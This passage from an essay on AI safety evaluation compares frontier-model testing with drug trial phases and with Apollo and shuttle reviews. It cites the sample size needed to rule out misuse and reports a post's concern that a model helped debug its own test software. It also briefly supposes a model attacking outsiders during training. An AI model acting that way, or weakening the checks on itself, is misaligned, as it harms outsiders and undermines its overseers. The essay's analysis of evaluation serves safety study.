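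The physician's statistical argument is stronger, and it uses no drug data, so it holds whether or not AI resembles medicine. To be 95% sure that fewer than one in 1,000 teams could get a dangerous ability out of a model, a laboratory would need about 3,000 attempts without a success. Laboratories typically rely on a few experts trying for a limited time. Nobody runs the full test, possibly because it would cost about $3 billion at $1 million per attempt.

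According to the same essay, the comparison is limited because drug phases are designed to protect the people who take the drug, not to stop someone from using it as a weapon. An AI lab that copied the phases perfectly would still have no defense against misuse, or against a model that attacks outsiders during training.

*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a post from April 2026, credits NASA's Moon landings to a sequence of missions, each with success criteria that the agency had to meet before the next, and to reviewers with the power to call a halt. It also argues that Anthropic followed the pattern that led to the Challenger disaster when it used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing the model. Anthropic disclosed the risk and went ahead, and the post argues that each release without a disaster makes the next shortcut feel safer.

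The post's warning about safe releases is sound, as the shuttle's 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster showed. But its claim that "no step was skipped" doesn't match the history of Apollo. NASA flew all three stages of the Saturn V rocket live on its first launch instead of testing them one flight at a time. Because the lunar module was late, NASA also sent Apollo 8 around the Moon before any crew had tested the module in space. It changed the sequence when it judged that the remaining evidence was good enough. Apollo's success supports careful judgment at each gate more than it supports never skipping one.

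The post also proposes at least 60 business days of outside testing for each frontier model. That is 12 weeks, twice the delay that Amodei called very substantial, so a company that adopted the rule alone could lose much of its lead. The post therefore calls for regulators to impose it on every company.

Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, raises a different objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He reads Amodei as claiming that good operations and moderate caution can make the risks of AI acceptably small. He accepts that this mostly works for today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for what it is trying to build. Drug phases, tape-out checks and readiness reviews are all forms of good operations, and their designers could usually limit a failure to one drug, one chip or one crew. If a future model could cause harm that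 nobody could contain, a laboratory might meet every condition that made these practices work and still be unsafe.
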